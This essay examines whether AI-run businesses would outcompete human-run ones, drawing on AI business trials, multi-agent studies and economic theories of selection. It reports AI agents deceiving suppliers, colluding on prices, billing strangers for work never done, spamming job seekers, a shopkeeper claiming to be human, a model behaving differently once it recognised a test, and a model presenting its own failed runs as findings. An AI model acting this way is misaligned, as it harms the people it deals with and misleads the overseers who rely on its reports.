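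The researchers tried separate reviewers, coders who reviewed one another, and review by the project manager, but none of these consistently closed the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some teams. The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements and to make one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anybody's code. In nearly every case, this brought the team close to the single agent or above it. A similar arrangement, with an independent ethics lead, also worked best when teams running on an older model, Opus 4.1, wrote consulting proposals.

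The experiments count against Patel's claim. The copies had no careers to protect and no conflicting goals, yet dividing the work among them was enough to change the result. The experiments do not show that people would have done better, because they included no human teams, and human organisations are notorious for the same failure. The remedy also required few resources, and an automated firm could adopt it without hiring anyone. But such a firm cannot assume that identical workers need no organisation.

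### Shared mistakes and missed targets

Copying software to every shop spreads its errors as easily as its skills. Suppose Pell Street grows to fifty shops, each with its own human buyer, and each buyer has a 2% chance of falling for a new kind of fraud that costs $10,000. On average, one buyer falls for it and the company loses about $10,000. If all fifty shops instead use the same buying software, and the fraud has a 2% chance of fooling it, the average loss is still $10,000, but the company has a 98% chance of losing nothing and a 2% chance of losing $500,000. With $200,000 in reserve, the company would almost certainly survive the fraud with human buyers, but it would have a 2% chance of going bankrupt with the software.

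Real copies would be somewhat less uniform, since each shop's software would see different sellers and bicycles. A company can also correct every copy at once, which is far quicker than retraining fifty people, but it has to notice the error first. Bohnsack and de Wet warn that automated systems can spread mistakes quickly when oversight is weak. Asking another copy to check the work may not help much if it misses the same errors. The failed reviews in *Aligning AI Teams* are consistent with this, but the study did not test whether reviewers built on a different model would have caught more.

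If Pell Street's competitors all buy the same software, they will all make the same mistake. None of them would lose ground to the others, so market selection would do little to eliminate the error. A firm that had kept its human buyers would gain from its rivals' mistake, provided it could survive the years in which the software was cheaper and usually right.

Another weakness comes from the targets that owners set. Chatterji and colleagues observe that companies can most readily delegate work with a clear objective, so machines tend to get the work that is easiest to measure. But Ruth can measure only part of what she wants. If she tells the software to maximise this year's profit, it could cut the time mechanics spend on brakes, which would raise profit at first but later cause accidents. Human managers chase bonuses in much the same way, but a manager may refuse to cut brake work because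 they care about something besides the bonus. Whether software would also refuse depends on its training.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, found that this kind of restraint can weaken in a team. Across twelve business tasks, teams of AI agents running on Opus 4.1 scored higher than single agents on business goals but lower on ethical guidelines. Ten of the tasks were consulting assignments modelled on cases where US federal agencies took action against companies. When some agents in a team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them. Single agents refused more often, but refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap.

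These teams did better on the business measures, which complicates the argument about competition. A hospital company whose software missed sepsis cases would have lower costs, at least until it faced lawsuits. How well it competed would depend on how quickly and heavily courts, customers and regulators responded. Where the response is weak, machine-run firms could gain an advantage partly because of their faults.

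These problems bring back the agency costs that automation was supposed to remove. With software in charge, Pell Street would save the $9,000 that Gwen's fondness for racing bicycles costs it, but it might lose more than that to a badly chosen target. Monitoring could become cheaper, because software can record every decision it makes, or more expensive, because somebody has to understand the records. Bonding is harder to replace, because Gwen has savings, a reputation and a career to lose, and the software has none of these. Its supplier could offer a guarantee, but then a company would again be answerable for the decisions. Patel himself expects the agency problem between AI managers and shareholders to be worse than the present one, which suggests that automation may do more to move agency costs to the top of the firm than to remove them.

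### Customers who want a person

A bank may want to meet a person before lending to Pell Street, and a customer whose brakes have failed will want to hold a person responsible. Swan AI's business reflects this. Its agents make the first approaches, but a human salesperson from the client's company takes over once a prospect agrees to a meeting. Swan also gives clients transcripts so that they can check what the agents have written in their name. Bohnsack and de Wet wonder whether an automated company might one day hire people because buyers, or their AI agents, had stopped responding to machines.

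It is hard to tell how much business depends on customers preferring human managers. Few people care who set the price of an inner tube, for example. Coase considered the idea that firms exist because customers prefer to buy from them, and rejected it because firms also flourish in trades where any such preference would be negligible. By the same reasoning, a preference for human managers would protect those managers only in trades where customers have that preference and will pay for it.

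### Removing people, or only using AI?

Most of the advantages described so far come from using AI, which a company can do while people remain in charge. Ruth's board could own fifty copies of the buying software, pool what the copies learn and have a central program read every record in the business. The relevant comparison is therefore between two firms with the same AI, one with people who can overrule it and one without. Comparing an automated firm with Pell Street as it is today would attribute gains from the software to the removal of people.

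Speed is the main exception, because nobody can approve a hundred price changes an hour. A board can still oversee them by setting limits and reviewing only unusual cases. Companies have worked this way for a long time. Chatterji and colleagues quote Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors in the 1920s: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

A human check is worth having for decisions where the losses people prevent by catching the software's mistakes are greater than the losses they cause by blocking good decisions and taking time. Suppose Pell Street's software proposes a lease on a second workshop. There is a 5% chance that the directors will catch a mistake that would have cost $40,000, which makes the check worth $2,000 on average. There is also a 2% chance that they will block a good lease worth $20,000, an average cost of $400, and the delay costs $500. The check therefore leaves the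 company $1,100 better off on average. A check isn't worth having for a $60 bicycle, because the bargain will be gone before anybody has read the listing. On these numbers, the best firm would have software buy the bicycles and people approve the leases, and it would beat both Pell Street as it is and a firm with no people.

If better software cuts the directors' chance of catching a costly mistake from 5% to 1%, their check is worth $400 but still costs $900. Supporters of the argument expect this to happen eventually with every kind of decision. Even then, a board that considered four such leases a year would cost Pell Street a net $2,000, or 2.5% of its profit. Governing decisions are rare compared with purchases and price changes, so human governing control should cost much less than human operating control. It would cost more in a business where strategy had to change every week, or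 where the directors delayed everything because they couldn't understand the proposals.

Economic theory has not yet settled whether machine-run firms would outperform human-run ones. Chatterji and colleagues describe a model by Ide and Talamàs in which AI can either complete projects alone or only help people with theirs. AI that works alone raises total output more and increases pay most for the most knowledgeable people, while AI that only assists does more for less knowledgeable workers. The higher output is a reason to give AI operating control by letting it finish jobs without help, but the model does not compare firms that have a human board with firms that lack one.

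Old companies may still lose to new ones because, as Chatterji and colleagues expect, established firms will find it expensive to rebuild their procedures around AI, while start-ups can design theirs from scratch. A highly automated newcomer could easily beat an established retailer that adds software to its old paperwork, but that would not show that the newcomer won by getting rid of people, since three people run Swan AI, which is a newcomer of this sort.

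Some owners might also keep a human in charge after it stopped being profitable, perhaps because they like directing others. Coase doubted that this desire could explain why most firms exist, but he did not dismiss the idea entirely. He noted that some small shopkeepers were said to earn less than their assistants.

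## How have AI-run businesses performed so far?

Since 2025 several companies have given AI systems a budget and told them to run a business. Most of those businesses lost money, although at least one recovered within months. All were small. The largest had $100,000 to spend, and most had $1,000 or less. These trials test whether software can run a small business without ruining it. They can't settle whether removing people helps, because none compared two firms that used the same AI but let people overrule it in only one.

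### Simulated vending machines

The longest series of results comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses. A model gets $500 and a vending machine on a San Francisco street, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. Without help, it searches the internet for suppliers, orders from them by email, moves stock from a storeroom to the machine and sets the prices. Sales vary with price, weather, season and the day of the week. The spot costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days running is eliminated.

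A simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, which is long enough for a model to lose track of its own plans. Andon Labs also made the simulation harder than its first version, based on problems with real vending machines. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or promise one thing and deliver another. A reliable supplier may go out of business, and customers may demand refunds at any time. The models that do best work steadily all year and get low prices on stock by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers.

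OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads the Vending-Bench table with an average closing balance of $15,515. GPT-6 Sol, also from OpenAI, came second with $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made $11,182. On Andon Labs' trend line, the best score has risen by about $822 a month.

*Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000. GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 is about a quarter of that. The $63,000 is a calculation, not a result anyone achieved. Andon Labs worked out that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, but a real shopkeeper who had to discover that strategy might make much less. The first version of the simulation, which was easier, did include a human score, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking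 beat it, according to Aigazine's *Kimi K2 model takes lead on Vending-Bench*. Neither comparison shows how an experienced vending operator would score on the current version.

Stronger models do not always earn more. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the most capable models available in November 2026, came only 12th in a simulated year of running a vending machine. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) that Fable recognised the test and had read the paper describing it. It recalled that every product in the simulation had a reference price, a base level of sales and a fixed sensitivity to price. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a suspected set-up and customers' complaints as exam questions. It bargained weakly, and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices. Because Fable doubted that its customers were real, it may run a real shop quite differently,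 and its rank is poor evidence of how well it would do there.

In the Arena version of the simulation, several models run machines at the same location, which makes it the closest of these tests to market selection. GPT-6 Sol won three of four games in September 2026 and finished with an average of $10,530, against $8,094 for Claude Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7. All three had earned more when they played alone, and GPT-6 Sol had the largest drop, about 27%. Part of the difference may have gone to customers as lower prices.

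Some models have tried to avoid that outcome by fixing prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest in which three models could email one another under pseudonyms. They began to coordinate prices once they learned they would be competing. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

The three models in the September games did not collude, but all of them deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments and wrote this down as its policy. A real supplier could stop deliveries or sue, so this conduct is probably more profitable in a simulation than in a real business.

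More honest AI agents may also earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than earlier Claude models, and that the company found none of the deception it had seen in them. Opus 4.8 earned less than those models, but they differ in many other ways, so better behaviour may not have caused the drop. The result is consistent with Shen and colleagues' consulting tasks, in which the teams of agents that did better on business goals did worse on ethics.

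### Office kiosks

In 2025 Anthropic let a version of its Claude model run a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shopkeeper, named Claudius, lost money over time. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products that staff asked for, but Anthropic concluded after the first phase that it "would not hire Claudius" if it were entering the vending business.

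The second phase went much better. Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping customer records, and added a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Anthropic reported that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. It also put an AI chief executive above Claudius, after which discounts fell by roughly 80%, according to CalcSnippets' *Project Vend’s Phase Two*, a short digest of the results. The digest also reports progress of $2,649 towards a $15,000 target for the third quarter, so the business became profitable but stayed tiny. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that the business still had problems with the law and with customers who manipulated the software.

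It is hard to tell what made the difference, because Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the management structure in the same period, and says there was no clean break between the phases. The customers were Anthropic staff, who tried harder to trick the shopkeeper than most shoppers would but were also more interested in it.

Another kiosk, in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, also had one AI agent running the machine and a second acting as chief executive. They started with $1,000. According to Futurism, the business still ended in financial ruin, after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

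Andon Labs, which worked with Anthropic on the first kiosk, reported between the two phases that none of the agents running its machines had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in to help (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The agents handled small tasks well, but planned badly and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered customers credits towards its happy-hour prices, which amounted to lending them money on terrible terms. The report is now more than a year old, and the models it covers are several generations behind those at the top of the Vending-Bench table.

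### A shop and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved from kiosks to leased premises with staff, a change its co-founder Lukas Petersson described at a business conference (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, *Fortune*, 2026). In each business, a lead agent acts as a "mechanical CEO" and passes purchasing, customer messages and deliveries to other agents, according to *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (Shopifreaks, 2026).

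Andon Market opened in San Francisco in April 2026. Its owners gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, as KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported. Luna advertised jobs, read applications, interviewed candidates by phone and hired two full-time workers. It also chose the stock and set the prices. However, it mismanaged the staff schedules and placed some large, unnecessary orders.

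Luna's early figures were poor. It had spent about $15,000 on stock and sold about $2,000 worth of goods, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*. The shop's loss can't be calculated from these figures alone, because they leave out rent and wages, and the unsold goods still had some value. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *When an AI agent opens a new store*, a piece on a website for independent shop owners, reports one founder, Axel Backlund, as saying that Luna could do each task of running a shop separately, but that perhaps "a strategic element" was missing.

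The shop's customers may not be typical either. SFist's *AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles* (2026) called the product range bizarre and boring, and predicted that most of the money would come from tourists who wanted to see a shop with an AI boss and might buy a mug as a souvenir. If that is right, even a profit at Andon Market would be weak evidence for machine-run retail, because the novelty would fade as such shops became common.

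Press coverage of these businesses tends to be more favorable than their financial results. Andon Labs also rented a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations. After two weeks, PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) presented the trial as a success. Mona's sales came to 44,000 Swedish kronor, or between $4,000 and $5,000, before the costs of coffee, rent and staff, according to Distill Intelligence's *Andon Labs*, a page that collects news about the company. Mona also accepted a loss on one event in return for publicity, which may have been sensible or may have reflected a familiar tendency to please people. Counting press stories would give too favorable a picture, because an AI-run café is news when customers come, while most cafés that fail close without an article.

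Both businesses are examples of AI as manager. Luna and Mona buy the stock and direct the staff, but Andon Labs provides the leases and the money and can end either trial. A shop with two employees also cannot test the advantages Patel expects from copying managers, or the risk that every shop in a chain places the same bad order of candles.

### Starting a business from nothing

AI agents have so far been very bad at finding customers, which is harder than running an office kiosk that customers already walk past.

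*GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a trial in which Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents with real money, gave GPT-5.6 Sol control of a working iPhone app. The agent had its own computer, $350 and unlimited use of the model for 24 hours, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It made some sound improvements to the app's code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66 and brought in no new revenue. The money in the agent's accounts fell to $250.50, and Bottleneck Labs put the overall loss at $447.

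In September 2026 the company repeated the trial with seven models, giving each a computer and $300 and running them for 72 hours. None of them earned anything, and some behaved alarmingly, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices at once. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Muse put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

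Computing was the largest expense in this trial. Running the seven agents cost about $2,800, nearly eight times the roughly $360 they spent on real purchases, even though they were inactive for much of the time. People who argue for machine-run firms often treat software labour as nearly free once it has been built.

The newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, had stricter rules and stronger models. Three models each invented and ran five real businesses. Each business had $1,000, a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting and email. The agents could create other agents to help them, but people were not allowed to help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the businesses opened on 30 November 2026 and ran for 77 hours. The rules banned unsolicited messages, which ruled out the tactics of Qwen and Grok. They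 also required easy refunds, delivery within 24 hours, and a product that customers couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Total sales | Average result per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 | $130 and $311 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything. It spent only about $65 per business on advertising, which limited its losses. An agent that opened five bank accounts and then did nothing would have beaten all three models, so the ranking is a bad measure of ability. Claude made 11 of the 12 sales, including four for a business called Santa Picked Up and four for one called Rescheck Desk. Another business, Same Day Funeral Programs, made only two sales and lost $503.

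Three days is not long enough to judge a new business. Many companies that people start would also show a loss after 77 hours, having paid for a website and some advertising, and the trial included no human founders for comparison. The trial is better evidence about whether an agent can set up a shopfront, take payments and deliver a product without help, which Claude did at least a few times. A year-long trial would show much better whether Claude could find enough customers to cover its costs.

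Despite their difficulties, the agents seem able to come up with business ideas. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who teaches entrepreneurship, describes asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. By his account, the model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water systems local governments were planning to build, before the projects went out to bid. It read the public agendas of 201 cities and counties to write the first issues. Mollick says he would have been impressed by the same plan from a team of business students after a full semester.

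Fable estimated a 20% to 40% chance of success. Mollick stopped before the business took any money, partly because he feared it would charge customers without giving them anything good in return. He suspected that it could make a real attempt with a few hours of human work a week. That would be a human-run firm with very little staff, and nothing in these trials suggests that an agent working alone would currently do better.

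### Buying a business that already works

An established company would be a fairer test in some ways, because it already has customers, records and products that sell. In July 2026 Skyfall AI, a start-up based in Toronto and San Francisco, announced it would buy such a company for up to $1 million and install an AI chief executive. It was looking for a small firm that sells software by subscription or sells goods online, according to Gizmodo's *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*. Its founders had first tried their AI on RollerCoaster Tycoon, a computer game about managing an amusement park.

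Skyfall's AI would control pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* reports that people would keep only the legal duties, such as signing the purchase documents, opening bank accounts and filing taxes. Skyfall would still own the business and could take control back from the AI.

Skyfall AI wants to double revenue within six months at a company it buys, and has promised to publish its failures as well as its successes. Hemmadi (2026), in *Skyfall AI wants to buy a small tech business*, reported the plan on 20 July, so the six months could not end before January 2027. The founders also hope to run companies with few or no people, according to BetaKit's *They helped pioneer deep learning in Canada* (2026). Because the purchase is meant to demonstrate Skyfall's own technology, they have a strong incentive to pick a business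 that suits their software.

Doubled revenue would also make the AI's performance look better than it was. Suppose Skyfall bought Pell Street, which takes in $1,000,000 a year and makes a profit of $80,000. The AI could double sales by cutting prices and advertising heavily, but turn the profit into a loss. A new owner with money to spend might raise sales even with Gwen still in charge. To learn what the AI added, Skyfall would have to compare Pell Street's profit with that of a similar company that got the same investment and kept its human manager.

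### Work with no clear right answer

Running a company involves a lot of work that nobody can mark automatically, such as deciding which problem matters or noticing that a result makes no sense. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks of this kind from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to colleagues.

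Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand over the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that 65% doesn't mean the models are two thirds of the way to taking over the task, since they may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones. Somebody would have to find and fix the mistakes in any work below the standard.

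GPT-6 Astra made one mistake that is particularly relevant to management. It ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the failures as an important finding about those models. A manager could easily make the same mistake with a company's sales figures. If a fault took Pell Street's website down every Sunday, software that reasoned this way might conclude that people do not buy bicycles on Sundays and close the workshop that day.

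In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models and four others on real Epoch tasks in November. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. A high rank on such an index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a colleague's job.

Epoch is a single research organisation, and 11 tasks are a small sample even of its own staff's work. But the tests use work that somebody actually wanted done, and they show how quickly things can change. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If other tasks are automated in the same way, software will take over management gradually, and a company may never explicitly decide to appoint an AI manager.

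A whole working day is harder for a model than a single task. ORGWorld, a simulation of nine-hour workdays, requires agents to keep up with changing duties while following an organisation's rules. Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Gemini 4 Carbon completed 55.4%, and 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. A board that bought a cheaper model might therefore get a much worse manager.

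### Investment funds and the choice of directors

Software has managed investments for far longer than it has run shops. A systematic hedge fund trades by rules that a computer applies with little or no daily human intervention, while a discretionary fund relies on its managers' judgement. Both report returns in the same way, so researchers can compare them over decades.

*Man vs. Machine* (Harvey, Rattray and colleagues, 2017) compared discretionary hedge funds, where people decide what to trade, with systematic ones, which trade by rules. It covered more than 9,000 funds from 1996 to 2014 and measured returns after fees, excluding the part that came from taking well-known kinds of risk. Among funds that trade shares, discretionary funds earned about 1.2% a year on this measure and systematic funds about 1.1%. The gap was much larger among macro funds, which bet on broad movements in markets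 such as currencies, interest rates and commodities. Systematic macro funds earned about 4.9% a year and discretionary ones about 1.6%. Several of the researchers worked for Man Group, an investment company that sells systematic funds, and would have had an interest in that result.

Funds that use AI to choose investments have a shorter record. *Do AI-powered mutual funds perform better?* (Chen and Ren, 2022) found that such funds beat comparable funds with human managers, partly because they traded less and so paid lower costs. They did not beat the market as a whole, so their lead mainly reflects the human managers' poor results. An investor could have got roughly the market's return from a low-cost index fund, which holds the shares in a list.

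The funds in both studies predate today's AI models, so their results don't measure what current AI can do. They are still the best evidence that software can make business decisions for years without a person approving each one. But trading suits software unusually well. A fund makes thousands of similar decisions and quickly learns what each one earned. Unlike a repair shop, it has no mechanics to supervise or customers whose brakes have failed. People also write the rules, decide how much risk to take and can switch the program off, so a systematic fund comes close to having AI as its manager but doesn't test how AI would perform as its board.

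Erel, Stern and colleagues (2021) applied machine learning to a corporate governance decision, the choice of company directors. In *Selecting Directors Using Machine Learning*, they tested whether an algorithm could predict which people would be good directors. They trained it on directors whom US companies appointed between 2000 and 2011, then tested it on appointments from 2012 to 2014. They measured a director's performance mainly by how much support shareholders gave that person in later elections.

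Directors whom the algorithm had rated poorly went on to get less support than those it had rated highly, and companies had often appointed them when more promising candidates seemed to be available. The poorly rated directors were more likely to be men, to have sat on many boards and to have large professional networks. Erel and colleagues took this as a sign that companies choose some directors for reasons other than the shareholders' interests.

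Votes are an imperfect measure, because shareholders may support a director who does little for the company or oppose one who stopped a bad merger. The algorithm also did not sit on a board or make board decisions. Ruth could use such a program to choose better directors for Pell Street, and she might gain more control over the company, because the directors would be less likely to be the chief executive's friends. She would lose some of that control only if she came to accept every recommendation without being able to tell good ones from bad.

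## Does capital move to better-performing firms fast enough to matter?

The AI agents in these trials mostly lost money, but later ones may run companies better than people do. If so, machine-run firms would take over business only as quickly as customers and investors moved to them. That could take less than ten years or more than a thousand, depending on how much better the firms were and how readily people moved money to them.

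### What competition rewards

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that an economist could predict which kinds of firm would survive without assuming that their managers knew what they were doing. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. The travellers who get far look wise but were only lucky. If the petrol stations were moved to another road, different travellers would get through, even though no one had changed direction.

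Companies can change in the same way. Suppose wages rise, and every businessman tells a researcher that he has kept the same number of workers. The firms that already relied more on machines now have lower costs than the others, so more of them survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. Business could come to depend on software by the same process even if no board decided to automate. This is probably the best support in economics for the claim that machines could gain control without anybody choosing it.

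But Alchian also argued that a firm can survive without making the largest possible profit. It needs to make some profit, and for that it only has to keep up with its actual competitors. As in a race, he wrote, "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf." Pell Street can keep making $80,000 a year next to a machine-run shop that makes $120,000. It is in danger only if the other shop's success causes Pell Street to lose money, for instance by forcing down the price of bicycles.

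Luck can keep a firm going for a long time too. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. The first machine-run company to prosper for a decade might also have been lucky, especially if thousands of others had failed. Alchian thought that managers who can't tell what caused a success tend to copy whatever successful companies have in common, so other firms might imitate the machine-run company anyway.

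Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, which Blume and Easley quote in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets* (2002). He argued that a business will prosper and gain the resources to expand whenever it happens to behave as an informed profit maximiser would, while other businesses lose resources and survive only if outsiders put in more. He thought this justified treating firms in general as if they maximised profit.

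The economist Sidney Winter replied by asking when selection could have that effect, and Hodgson (1994) later developed this critique in *Optimisation and Evolution*. For selection to work, profitable firms have to use their profits to grow. They also have to keep the habits that made them profitable, because selection achieves little if this year's best firm behaves differently next year. Software might meet the second condition better than people do, since a copy of a program behaves the same way as the original, at least until the supplier updates it.

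Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which the best firms came to dominate, but it assumed that prices never changed and that all firms could use the same technology. Nelson and Winter warned that the most profitable way to run a firm might depend on market conditions, which change as some firms grow and others shrink.

Even a firm that maximises its expected profit may not last. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which owners choose how much profit to withdraw. The owners maximise their expected return by withdrawing everything above a certain reserve, so a long enough run of losses will use up the reserve and bankrupt the firm. If Ruth told the software to maximise the value of her dividends, it might run Pell Street with very little cash, and a more cautious manager like Gwen could still be in business after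 the software's firm had failed.

### How long would replacement take?

Simple arithmetic shows how long machine-run firms would take to outgrow human-run ones under the replacement route. Let A be the capital of all machine-run firms and H the capital of all human-run firms. Suppose each group reinvests its returns, so that A grows at a constant yearly rate g_A and H at a constant rate g_H. After t years, A has multiplied by (1 + g_A)ᵗ and H by (1 + g_H)ᵗ. If s is the machine-run share of all capital, then s/(1 − s) is simply A divided by H, so

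sₜ/(1 − sₜ) = s₀/(1 − s₀) × ((1 + g_A)/(1 + g_H))ᵗ.

If machine-run firms start with 1% of capital, s₀/(1 − s₀) is 1/99. They reach half of capital when the left side equals 1, so the ratio of A to H has to grow 99-fold. The table assumes human-run firms grow by 10% a year.

| Yearly growth of machine-run firms | Years from 1% to half of all capital | Further years from half to 90% |
|---|---|---|
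| 15% | 103 | 49 |
| 30% | 28 | 13 |
| 100% | 8 | 4 |

An advantage of five percentage points a year would be enormous for most businesses, but machine-run firms would still need a century to hold half of all capital. If they grew 100% a year, they would reach half in eight years. Some start-ups grow that fast for a while, but a whole group of firms would find that rate much harder to sustain once the group was large.

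The same equation gives a rough estimate of the pressure to remove human boards. Suppose Pell Street has $800,000 of capital and reinvests its entire $80,000 profit, a return of 10%. In the earlier example of a board that reviewed leases after the software had become very good, the reviews cost the company a net $2,000 a year. A rival with the same software and no board would earn 10.25%. Starting from 1% of capital, such rivals would need about 2,000 years to reach half. If the board's vetoes cost enough to cut the return from 10% to 9%, the rivals would need about 500 years.

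So reinvested profit alone would not force owners to give up governing control unless human boards cost their firms far more than this. Otherwise, the pressure would have to come from a faster mechanism.

Machine-run firms would gain share faster with outside investment than by reinvesting profits alone. If they grow by 15% a year from their own profits, and investors add new money equal to another 15% of the firms' capital each year, they grow by 30% a year, and the time they take to reach half of all firms' capital falls from 103 years to 28. Investors could also move money out of human-run firms, and this shift would depend more on what investors expected than on what the firms earned. If investors moved 5% of human-run firms' capital to machine-run firms each year, the machine-run share would go from 1% to half in a little over 13 years, even if both kinds of firm earned the same return.

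Moving capital between companies is harder than trading their shares, however. If Ruth sells her Pell Street shares to a neighbour and buys shares in a machine-run company from another investor, the owners change but neither company gains or loses any equipment. Capital moves when a growing company sells new shares or borrows, and when a shrinking one pays out its profits, sells its equipment or closes. A workshop full of bicycle stands may be worth little to anybody else, so its owners may keep using it for years after it would no longer be worth building.

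Diminishing returns slow the process. Machine-run firms would presumably start in the businesses that suit them best, such as selling software online, and find later markets harder. Suppose they grow by 30% a year until they hold 10% of capital and by 15% a year after that. They would take about 14 years to get from 1% to 10% and another 49 to reach half, for a total of 64 years rather than the 28 it would take without the slowdown. If they had no advantage in some large part of the economy, they might never reach half.

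### Patient owners and mistaken investors

How fast a firm grows depends only partly on its return. Blume and Easley model an economy in which each firm has a single owner, who can invest only in that firm and must fund its growth from its earnings. In their model, a firm's survival depends on its return multiplied by its owner's patience.

Economists measure patience with a discount factor. An owner with a discount factor of 0.96 values a dollar next year at 96 cents today. Suppose a machine-run firm turns each dollar into $1.15 in a year, but its owner has a discount factor of only 0.90. Multiplying the two numbers gives 1.035. For a human-run firm that turns each dollar into $1.10 and whose owner has a discount factor of 0.96, the product is 1.056. If these numbers stay the same, the human-run firm gradually drives out the more profitable machine-run firm, because its more patient owner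 takes less money out of the business.

In this model, when owners are equally patient, profit-maximising firms drive out the rest, much as Friedman expected. But prices change as firms grow, which can keep the economy from settling down. If the most efficient bicycle dealers expand, the price of a used bicycle falls, and repairs may become more profitable. Blume and Easley give examples in which firms that use different technologies grow and shrink in endless cycles. The table's constant growth rates are therefore a simplification, and machine-run firms could lose an early lead.

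Outside investors should speed up selection, but they can also prevent it. If every investor knew which firms were best, nobody would fund the others, leaving nothing to select. If investors disagree, a badly run firm can survive for as long as its backers have money, so it matters whether investors who back the wrong firms eventually lose their wealth.

Under some conditions, wealth shifts toward investors with more accurate beliefs. Suppose two investors save the same share of their wealth and bet every year on whether the coming year will be good or bad for machine-run firms. One knows that the real chance of a good year is 60%, so she puts 60% of her savings on a good year and 40% on a bad one. The other believes the chance is 80% and divides his savings accordingly. His wealth relative to hers rises by a third after a good year (80/60) but halves after a bad one (20/40). Because he bets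 too much on good years, the ratio of his wealth to hers falls to about 35% of its starting value after six good years and four bad ones.

*Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000) shows that if all investors are equally patient and some have accurate beliefs, only those with accurate beliefs survive in the long run. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extends this result to a broad class of economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event. In these economies, how much investors dislike risk affects how they invest but not who survives.

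Real markets are far from complete. For instance, nobody sells a contract that pays out if software runs Pell Street worse than Gwen would have, and it is hard to bet against a private start-up. Blume and Easley show that in incomplete markets, wealth may not move to the investors with more accurate beliefs. Optimists may bid up a company's share price so much that sensible investors see little point in saving and spend instead. This is the best choice for the sensible investors, but their wealth shrinks, and the optimists hold a growing share of total wealth.

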